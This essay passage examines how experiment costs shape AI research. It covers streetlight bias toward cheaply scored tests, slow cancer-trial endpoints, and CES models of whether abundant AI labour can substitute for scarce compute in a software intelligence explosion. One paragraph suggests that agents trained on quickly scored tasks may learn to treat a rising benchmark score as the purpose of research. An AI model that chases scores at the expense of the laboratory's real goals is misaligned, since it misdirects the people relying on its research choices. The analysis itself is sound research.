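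The speedrun gives some idea of how real yields change. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost around $200 of labour up to about the 19th record, while contributors were mostly importing or adapting known techniques, and about $2,500 after that. The cost then stayed roughly level while training time fell by another 57%, so cheap ideas don't have to run out as steadily as they do in the table. The $200 figure also excludes the work of inventing the techniques that contributors borrowed.

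### When cheap tests mislead

The value of a test that uses little compute is proportional to its reliability. If only a tenth of the measured gain survives in the final model, the scaffolding idea's advantage over the pretraining idea falls from 100 times to 10. The advantage would disappear only if the scaffolding test were a hundred times less reliable than the pretraining test. Researchers therefore have reason to check the ideas that do well in a moderately misleading test, as the arithmetic of false positives also suggests, but they seldom have reason to give up experiments that use little compute.

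A more serious problem is that a test may be too small to detect the gain. Suppose the 1% is one percentage point on a benchmark like SWE-bench, where two scaffolds each solve about half the tasks. Measuring the difference between them with a standard error of half a point takes 20,000 independent rollouts of each. At the earlier median price of $3.26 per rollout, that costs about $130,000, slightly more than the pretraining test. The pretraining idea would then be worth about ten times as much per dollar.

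That calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes part of the noise, and a gain in speed is much easier to measure than a gain in success rate. It still shows that the cost in the rule has to be the cost of an answer the laboratory can trust, which can be a thousand times the cost of one quick run.

### Where a sound preference becomes a bias

*Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) describes a psychological bias that makes people more likely to search where it is easier to look. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is reasonable to start where looking is easy, but the man is mistaken if he lets the light change his belief about where the keys are, or if he keeps looking there after he has searched the area thoroughly.

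The same distinction applies to experiments. A laboratory that tests hundreds of scaffolding ideas before one pretraining idea may be following the rule exactly. Streetlight bias occurs when the laboratory applies the rule with wrong numbers, or when the people or agents choosing the experiments have goals other than the laboratory's gain.

One likely error is to overvalue whatever the test measures, because a benchmark score is definite and arrives the same day, while the usefulness of a new architecture is a guess. The speedrun's maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs", whereas people more often changed the architecture or the surrounding system, which is more likely to help other models. An agent that valued a 0.5% gain from tuning as highly as a 0.5% gain from a new component would set v or q too high for the tuning. But METR also thinks few large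 improvements were left when the agents started, so tuning may have been their best option.

Training may push agents in the same direction. Reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can score quickly, which is why DeepSeek made limited use of it for software engineering. An agent with much more practice at quickly scored work will probably be better at it, and a laboratory should consider this when assigning tasks. Letting the same agent decide what the laboratory works on is dangerous, because it may have learned to treat a rising score as the purpose of research.

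This explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody appears to have trained two otherwise identical agents, one on short scorable tasks and one on long projects, and compared the research they choose. Outsiders don't even know whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on the speedrun itself.

Rewards for visible progress can distort the choice of project even when everyone's estimates are correct. A researcher who tests 20 of the scaffolding ideas has an 88% chance of at least one success to report, compared with a 5% chance for a researcher who spends the same months on the pretraining idea. If promotion depends on having something to show, the scaffolding project is safer for the researcher, even when the pretraining project is worth more to the company.

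### Cancer trials with slow endpoints

The best evidence that slow feedback can distort research comes from medicine. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013), a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015, Budish, Roin and Williams examined clinical trials of cancer treatments from 1973 to 2011. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer. The trial is quick if the patients would otherwise die within a year or so, but it can outlast a patent if most of them would survive for a decade.

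For example, a company paid for a prostate cancer trial that treated patients whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute paid for another that treated patients whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for cancers that had returned after treatment. This pattern alone doesn't establish a bias, because early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, and even a planner who cared only about patients would prefer quicker projects, other things being equal.

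Budish and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons using leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers, regulators accept surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements such as blood-cell counts that stand in for survival, so trials can be short even when patients live for many years. Research on these cancers did not decline as survival rose. Among cancers with short survival, where a surrogate would save little time, blood cancers received about as much research as other cancers. So blood cancers don't seem to have attracted more trials just because they were easier to study.

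This suggests that the delay itself discouraged research, but a sensible planner would also have responded to it. In the second comparison, private and public funders both ran fewer trials where results took longer, but the drop was steeper for private funders. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. The sponsor was unknown for about half of all trials, which weakens the comparison but would bias it only if the missing data were related to survival time.

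Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. They assume that additional research on slow cancers would have been as productive as research on blood cancers, and they include losses that even a perfectly patient funder would not have avoided.

Private and public funders could differ for two reasons. Companies may be too impatient, and patents usually start running when a company invents a drug, so a long trial leaves fewer years to profit from it. The study can't separate these explanations. Patent timing matters little when choosing between an experiment that takes a day and one that takes a month. Impatience could well affect AI research too, since AI companies compete to release models every few months, but the size of the effect in the study can't be applied to AI research.

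Medicine and AI also differ because regulators make a drug company wait for the slow result before it can sell the drug, whereas an AI laboratory can choose its own proxy. Slow feedback mainly causes medical research to go undone, but in AI it may more often lead people to do the research with a bad test. Medicine sometimes relies on bad tests too. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* cites a count of 23 cancer drugs that regulators approved on surrogate results between 2008 and 2012 and that later went through trials with harder outcomes, of which only 5 extended patients' lives.

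### How a decent result can stop a search

A search can also narrow when everyone is rational and all the data are accurate. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models a group of people who each choose one project in each of two rounds. The value of every chosen project becomes public after the first round, and any number of people can then choose the best of them.

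One example in the paper has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no information at the start, the people try all five projects and then move to the best. Each earns 14.6 on average, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it in both rounds earns a certain 12. Someone who explores alone in the first round earns 3.6 on average, then moves to a project worth 15 if the exploration succeeded and otherwise takes the 6. The average total is 11.4, which is less than 12, so nobody explores. Each person earns 12, and the group never finds a project worth 15. Exploring would help the others, but the person who explores would bear the whole expected loss.

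In an online experiment with 180 participants, revealing a middling project lowered the group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding the best one by 56%. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference. When only one person could profit from each project, the effect disappeared, because the others had to look elsewhere.

Research on the genes behind diseases follows a similar pattern. Scientists studying Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, found a moderately promising gene in 1982 and concentrated on it. They didn't identify the true cause until 1999. After weak early leads for Gardner syndrome, researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. Across thousands of diseases, a middling early discovery made a later breakthrough less likely than a poor one did. Hoelzemann and colleagues report a difference of 16 percentage points and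 a delay of 2.8 years in their introduction, but 11 points and 1.7 years in their main analysis. To test whether the early discovery caused the difference, they used scientists' tendency to start with genes shared with mice, which are convenient to experiment on, and still found the effect.

Openly published AI research fits this model better than research inside a company. Academic groups can all build on a published scaffold that works fairly well, and each has a reason to leave riskier ideas to someone else. A company owns all of its results and can tell its people to explore, or its AI agents, as Anthropic did in its weak-to-strong experiment. Competition between companies should also weaken the effect, and secrecy limits how much they can free-ride on one another. The risk inside a company is greatest if it rewards each agent or team separately and shows them all the same leaderboard.

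### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for narrowing on a much larger scale. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identify about 311,000 that used AI. They used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread in this space.

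Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than those that didn't, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The availability of data explained where scientists used AI, while popularity and funding priorities hardly did. AI tools work best where others have already collected plenty of measurements.

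Scientists had good personal reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times more papers, received nearly five times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. Hao and colleagues found similar advantages when they compared scientists whose early careers were alike, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused them.

The contraction is small, at under 5%, and the measure depends on the single paper farthest from the centre of each sample. A second measure, of how evenly papers spread over topics, also showed more concentration. But the papers that built on any one AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that built on other papers.

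The study provides little direct evidence about automated AI research. It excludes computer science, most of the papers used older methods such as image classifiers, and people chose all the topics. Its most relevant finding is that a tool can benefit each user while narrowing the field. If every laboratory used agents built on the same few models, a shared tendency to choose tasks with plenty of data could narrow research more than it does among scientists who think differently from one another.

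### Ways to keep large experiments in the running

A laboratory can reserve part of its compute for large experiments, so that it doesn't have to weigh them against small ones every week. Public funding has protected slow cancer trials in a similar way, and the Shanghai laboratory described earlier reserved most of its chips for pretraining. Nobody has published how AI companies divide their experimental budgets. Reserving 10% while small experiments are still far ahead loses about 10% of the gains, but the laboratory keeps learning how often large experiments succeed. It needs to know this to tell when small experiments have fallen behind, and in the earlier example they are ten times worse than large ones after 1,000 ideas.

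Abundant labour can also improve the large experiments. Spending $1,000 of AI labour on planning and debugging adds under 1% to the cost of the pretraining test, but makes the scaffolding test nine times as expensive. If the planning raises the pretraining idea's chance of success from 5% to 10%, it doubles the value of every GPU-hour spent on the test. Forethought lists better experiment design among the main ways to get more from scarce chips, though some of its interviewees expected little from it.

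Early stopping helps most where failures are common. If a laboratory could recognise four fifths of failing pretraining ideas after a fifth of the run, the average test would take about 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 50,000. The laboratory would also wrongly stop some good ideas that start slowly, as larger batches did in reinforcement learning. Even if it lost a fifth of the working ideas this way, it would still find about twice as many per GPU-hour as before.

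A better proxy lowers the cost of every later test in its area. The Framingham Heart Study followed people for decades and led to blood pressure and LDL cholesterol being accepted as signs of heart risk. Companies could then win approval for drugs such as statins without waiting for data on deaths. Williams (2019) uses this case in *What inventions are we missing?* to argue that research on proxies may have a large social return, and notes that the age-adjusted US death rate from heart disease has halved since 1968.

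Establishing a good proxy takes many experiments, however. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that researchers must first run many trials with the slow outcome to show that a surrogate predicts it, which uses up some of the time saved. For pretraining, researchers would have to train many pairs of small and large models and compare the results. Suppose this took 500,000 GPU-hours and produced a test that used 5,000 GPU-hours per idea and had a reliability of 0.8. Compared with full-scale testing, the test would save more compute than it took to develop after about 15 ideas, not counting the runs needed to confirm the winners. Developing it would therefore be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of ideas, but not for a single team with three ideas and a deadline.

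### How to detect a bias

Streetlight bias is better judged by the gains from a laboratory's most recent experiments than by its count of small and large ones, because a laboratory that chooses well may still run hundreds of small tests for each large one. Such a laboratory moves compute towards whichever area returns more, so the last GPU-hour in each area should bring about the same gain. A laboratory is biased towards scaffolding if it keeps running scaffolding tests even though the latest ones consistently return less per GPU-hour than its latest pretraining tests. The comparison should measure both gains in the final model and include failed experiments.

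Collecting that evidence would take a lot of compute. Twenty large experiments would use a million GPU-hours, and if each had a 5% chance of success, there would still be a 36% chance that all of them would fail. A laboratory would need records from many projects, and would have to test some compute-intensive ideas that it was inclined to reject. Choosing those ideas at random would show whether it had been rejecting the wrong ones.

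Agents are easier to test than laboratories. Researchers could give an agent pairs of proposals that the rule ranks equally, stating each proposal's cost, chance of success, gain and reliability. They could vary how soon each proposal produces a score, adjusting its cost to compensate for the delay. An agent that consistently chose the proposal with the quicker score would be showing a bias. Experts could make the same choices for comparison.

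The closest evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents open-ended projects. The agents chose small datasets although they had the resources to use better ones, so scarcity can't easily explain the choice. A preference for easy measurements could explain it, but so could a poor sense of the time available.

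## How experiment costs change the returns to research

When AI takes over research work, a laboratory's supply of labour can grow much faster than its supply of chips. How much this speeds up software progress depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute. Economists model this with a formula called a production function, and much of the argument about a software intelligence explosion is about the value of one number in that formula.

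### The speed limit under fixed compute

The usual choice is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, and L is cognitive labour from people or AI. Each equals 1 today, so Y = 5 means progress is five times as fast as now. α is the weight on compute. At today's values, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − α)%.

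The disputed number, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, a fixed amount of labour can always replace a unit of compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), known as the Cobb–Douglas function. Extra labour then helps less and less, but enough of it can still make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below 0, some shortages of compute are too large for any amount of labour to make up for.

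If compute stays at 1, both inputs have a weight of one half, and ρ is negative, the pace has a limit however much labour grows. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the bracket falls towards one half and the pace approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 2^2.5, or about 6, at ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32, at ρ = −0.2.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
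|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI writers took a ρ of −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing and argued that, at this value, a software explosion would end early. Near the maximum speed of progress, additional AI researchers add almost nothing, and progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Tom Davidson reports in the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15.

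These limits also depend on the assumption of equal weights, which Davidson treats as less important. If compute has weight α, the maximum is α^(1/ρ). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, and in a competitive market that share should equal α. With α at two thirds instead of one half, the maximum drops from 6 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

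### Davidson's replies and their objections

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because the estimates from other industries come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The formula supports this reason. If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, the pace rises by a factor of 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.40 at −0.2 and 1.38 at −0.4. Real data are far too noisy to distinguish these factors, but the limit on how much extra labour can raise the pace ranges from a factor of 6 at ρ = −0.4 to no limit at ρ = 0.

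He also points out that estimates over longer periods are usually closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. But a laboratory has to test a new way of doing research, and if the test is a month-long training run, faster thinking won't shorten it. The economic estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

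Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers. Forethought's own interviews don't clearly support this. Four of the five researchers estimated that a company with 900 times the labour would have an overall speed-up of 10 times or less, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2 or lower with equal weights.

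A stronger reply is that research needs experiments, but better software reduces the compute each one needs. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have historically had this effect. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles the pace of research at any value of ρ, so a fixed number of chips no longer puts a fixed limit on that pace.

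The objection is that a laboratory may need near-frontier experiments. If it uses its more efficient software to train better models with the same compute, a near-frontier experiment still takes as many GPU-hours as before, and the laboratory can't run more of them. It could instead stop improving its best model for a while and make experiments smaller. That would give it more AI researchers, but they would be no more capable than the ones it had.

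Davidson answers that laboratories might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that software progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, but it did not.

Anson Ho's analysis in the Epoch AI newsletter weakens that historical argument. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a developer who adopted it once and then trained bigger models each year would have measured rising software efficiency without discovering anything new. Measured progress could therefore have stayed fast while discovery slowed. If hardware were fixed, this source of progress would stop.

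The same point affects estimates of the returns to research, r. If efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r appears to be 1. But if half of that efficiency growth, measured in doublings, came from larger training runs rather than research, r is only 0.5.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

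T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms make the model more capable. Once A exceeds T, further algorithmic improvements have no effect until training compute grows. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could therefore have better algorithms than it can use.

However, they also suggest why history may be a poor guide. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that excel in small training runs while compute was growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for such methods and find them. Ho thinks they are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found more already, but he doesn't rule it out. He thinks better data, such as improved reinforcement-learning tasks, might still raise capability without a larger training run.

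Davidson's broadest reply is that AI can improve by several routes. He calls the CES function with a negative ρ a "weakest link" model, because a shortage of one input eventually holds back everything. He proposes instead a "strongest link" model, in which a laboratory uses whichever route makes the best use of plentiful labour. In that model, a shortage of compute prevents an explosion only if it blocks every route.

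This reply works only if at least one route can produce enough progress on its own. Josephson doubts that any can, because in his team's research the improvements that helped most at scale also took the most compute to find and validate. If that pattern continues, researchers can still pursue the routes whose experiments need little compute, but those routes will yield only limited progress.

### Opposite answers from four laboratories

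Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on what AI companies bought to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, meaning that each becomes much less useful without more of the other.

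The estimate relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant

In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff (σ) is estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if compute became ten times cheaper relative to the average wage, a company would use about 380 times as much research compute per employee. This suggests that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

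The other model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If results from experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are reliable, x is 1,000. This model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

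The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls tenfold while frontier training runs grow a thousandfold, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. The companies in the data spent a growing share of their money on compute. If research needs compute itself, they shifted spending toward an input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if it can substitute for other inputs. But if research needs near-frontier experiments, they spent more on these even as the price rose, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

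To see what this means for an explosion, Whitfill and Wu use this equation for software progress:

growth in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is now the quality of the software, F is the research effort that the CES function produces, and θ is a constant. λ accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel, and φ describes how past progress affects later discoveries. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which is the same as r above 1. If σ is below 1, F has a maximum, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. If φ were above 1, human researchers could already cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

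The choice between the models therefore depends on whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale. However, the current level of extrapolation isn't enough to escape the limit, because a constant x changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion, whether it is 10 or 1,000. AI researchers would have to keep raising x by predicting large training runs from smaller and smaller experiments. Each tenfold increase in x has the same effect as ten times as many chips for research, but it also means predicting across a gap ten times as wide. In the pretraining studies, successful predictions covered a roughly 60-fold gap in compute.

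The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company. In the near-frontier model, this assumption keeps the number of experiments constant unless x changes. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's very close fit to the data is much weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and Denain later found that final training runs accounted for only a small part of R&D compute spending. If the true ratio of research compute to training compute changed over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

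The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks left the results qualitatively unchanged, which is true for the near-frontier model but only partly for the baseline. When the baseline used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with complements. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ was 0.89, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a maximum speed-up of roughly 300 times. The evidence for strong substitution is therefore weaker than the headline estimate of 2.58 implies.

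### Two areas with different speed-ups

The CES function treats AI research as one activity, although experiments cost far more in some areas than in others. Suppose that 30% of research, such as work on kernels and scaffolds, speeds up 30-fold, while the remaining 70% speeds up only 2-fold because it has to wait for large experiments. If progress in one area can substitute for progress in the other, the overall speed is a weighted average:

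0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4

If each area needs the other, the slower work takes up most of the time:

1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ 30 + 0.7 ÷ 2) = 2.8

These are the CES results for ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, with the two areas as inputs. The Cobb–Douglas function gives 4.5. Making the fast area infinitely fast would raise the figure of 2.8 only to 2.9, while doubling the speed of the slow area would raise it to 5.4. In the pure strongest-link case, the fast area can supply everything the laboratory wants, so it moves all its work there and progresses 30 times as fast.

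Real research has elements of both cases. A kernel that halves the cost of a training step and a better dataset are each useful without the other, which favours the weighted average. But some costs add together, so the part that hasn't improved limits the total saving. If generating rollouts accounts for 80% of the cost of reinforcement learning, making generation free would cut the total cost to a fifth. After that, only a cheaper update step would reduce it further. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar example to show how AI could cause a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the parts AI can't improve come to dominate.

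### How r falls as cheap improvements run out

A growth spurt can also end because the fast area reaches a ceiling. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that already achieves 50% of a chip's possible performance can improve by at most a factor of two. In the example above, once the fast area can't improve further, the weighted average drops from 10.4 to 1.4, even though AI researchers work as quickly as before.

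This lowers r over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling of cumulative research effort yields one doubling of efficiency from areas with cheap experiments and 0.4 of a doubling from areas with expensive ones. That makes r 1.4, above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. If the cheap areas contribute half as much with each further doubling of effort, while the expensive areas contribute the same amount, r falls to 0.9, then to 0.65, and eventually approaches 0.4. Efficiency has risen only 2.6-fold by the time r drops below 1.

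If the contribution from areas with cheap experiments shrinks by only 10% at each step, r stays above 1 for five doublings of effort, and efficiency rises about 68-fold over those doublings. The acceleration is still temporary, but large enough to matter a great deal. We can't tell these cases apart using an average r from past data, because r starts at 1.4 in both.

If ρ is negative, r falls further as labour grows and compute stays fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1% more labour raises the pace of progress by 0.5% today. With 900 times as much labour and the same compute, it raises the pace by only 0.2% at ρ = −0.2 and 0.06% at ρ = −0.4. Suppose r would be 2 if labour and compute grew together. With compute fixed, r starts at 1 and falls to about 0.4 at ρ = −0.2, or 0.12 at ρ = −0.4, once labour has grown 900-fold. Under Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0), r stays at 1.

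Davidson argues that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 is small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by these figures, when labour has grown 900-fold, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at −0.2, and the feedback that would sustain it is more than twice as strong.

How soon researchers run out of improvements that take little compute to test also depends on where AI helps most. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results take little compute to check, as in inference optimization, than in the design of new architectures. A laboratory that pursued the largest gain per GPU-hour would exhaust the improvements in those areas first, so rapid early progress would be weak evidence that r will stay high.

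### What the forecasts assume about experiments

Forecasters who agree about how capable AI will become at research can still disagree about a software intelligence explosion because they treat experiments differently. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI has automated AI software research. It holds compute for experiments constant and lets cognitive labour grow in proportion to the level of software. Better software therefore contributes to further research mainly by adding labour, and the outcome depends on how much that labour can achieve with the same compute.

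The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, models the number of experiments researchers can run as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function of coding labour and experiment compute. METR (2026) describes this treatment of labour and compute as similar to Cobb–Douglas. The model treats "research taste", the ability to choose valuable experiments, as a separate factor. Scarce chips can therefore limit the number of experiments while better taste continues to raise the value of each one.

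That makes an explosion easier than in a model where labour only adds more experiments, but it requires an estimate of how much taste can improve. Such estimates start from differences between human researchers, and extending them to superhuman AI is largely guesswork. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, in large part because it expects smaller speed-ups from AI before then.

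Ho and Whitfill give more weight to compute. Their estimate of r for language models divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

In natural logarithms, software efficiency grows by 1.1 a year, which means it triples, while OpenAI's compute spending grows by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. The weights are the shares of compute and labour in research spending. If AI increases only the labour and the production function is Cobb–Douglas, r falls to a third of its value, or 0.32. The other estimates, which use the number of published papers to measure research effort, have central values above 1, but these also fall below 1 after this adjustment.

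Ho now thinks that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. In the same formula, tenfold growth gives an r of 2.0, or 0.67 with fixed compute. His argument about larger training runs would lower r further. He therefore leans against runaway acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives 10–40% for almost the same event, so they disagree more about the arguments than about the outcome.

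Ho and Whitfill don't regard their own model as reliable either. It has no firm limit on how much research can run in parallel, so in the model a sudden, huge increase in researchers produces almost immediate progress, even though real experiments take time. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much their progress suffers. The budgets would need to differ widely, because ρ barely affects the result of a twofold change.

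Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a value for ρ. They combine staff, experiment compute and AI labour into a single measure of research effort, and ask how much that effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if this product exceeds 1:

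return to research × rise in research effort per index point × 6.5

The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and index scores. The return to research is assumed to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. An index point then has to raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, though they think the gain per point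 is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The comparison depends on how experiments are treated. The 9% is a measure of people's productivity, while the threshold applies to research effort as a whole, including compute. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. But if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The original 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the adjusted 3% would not.
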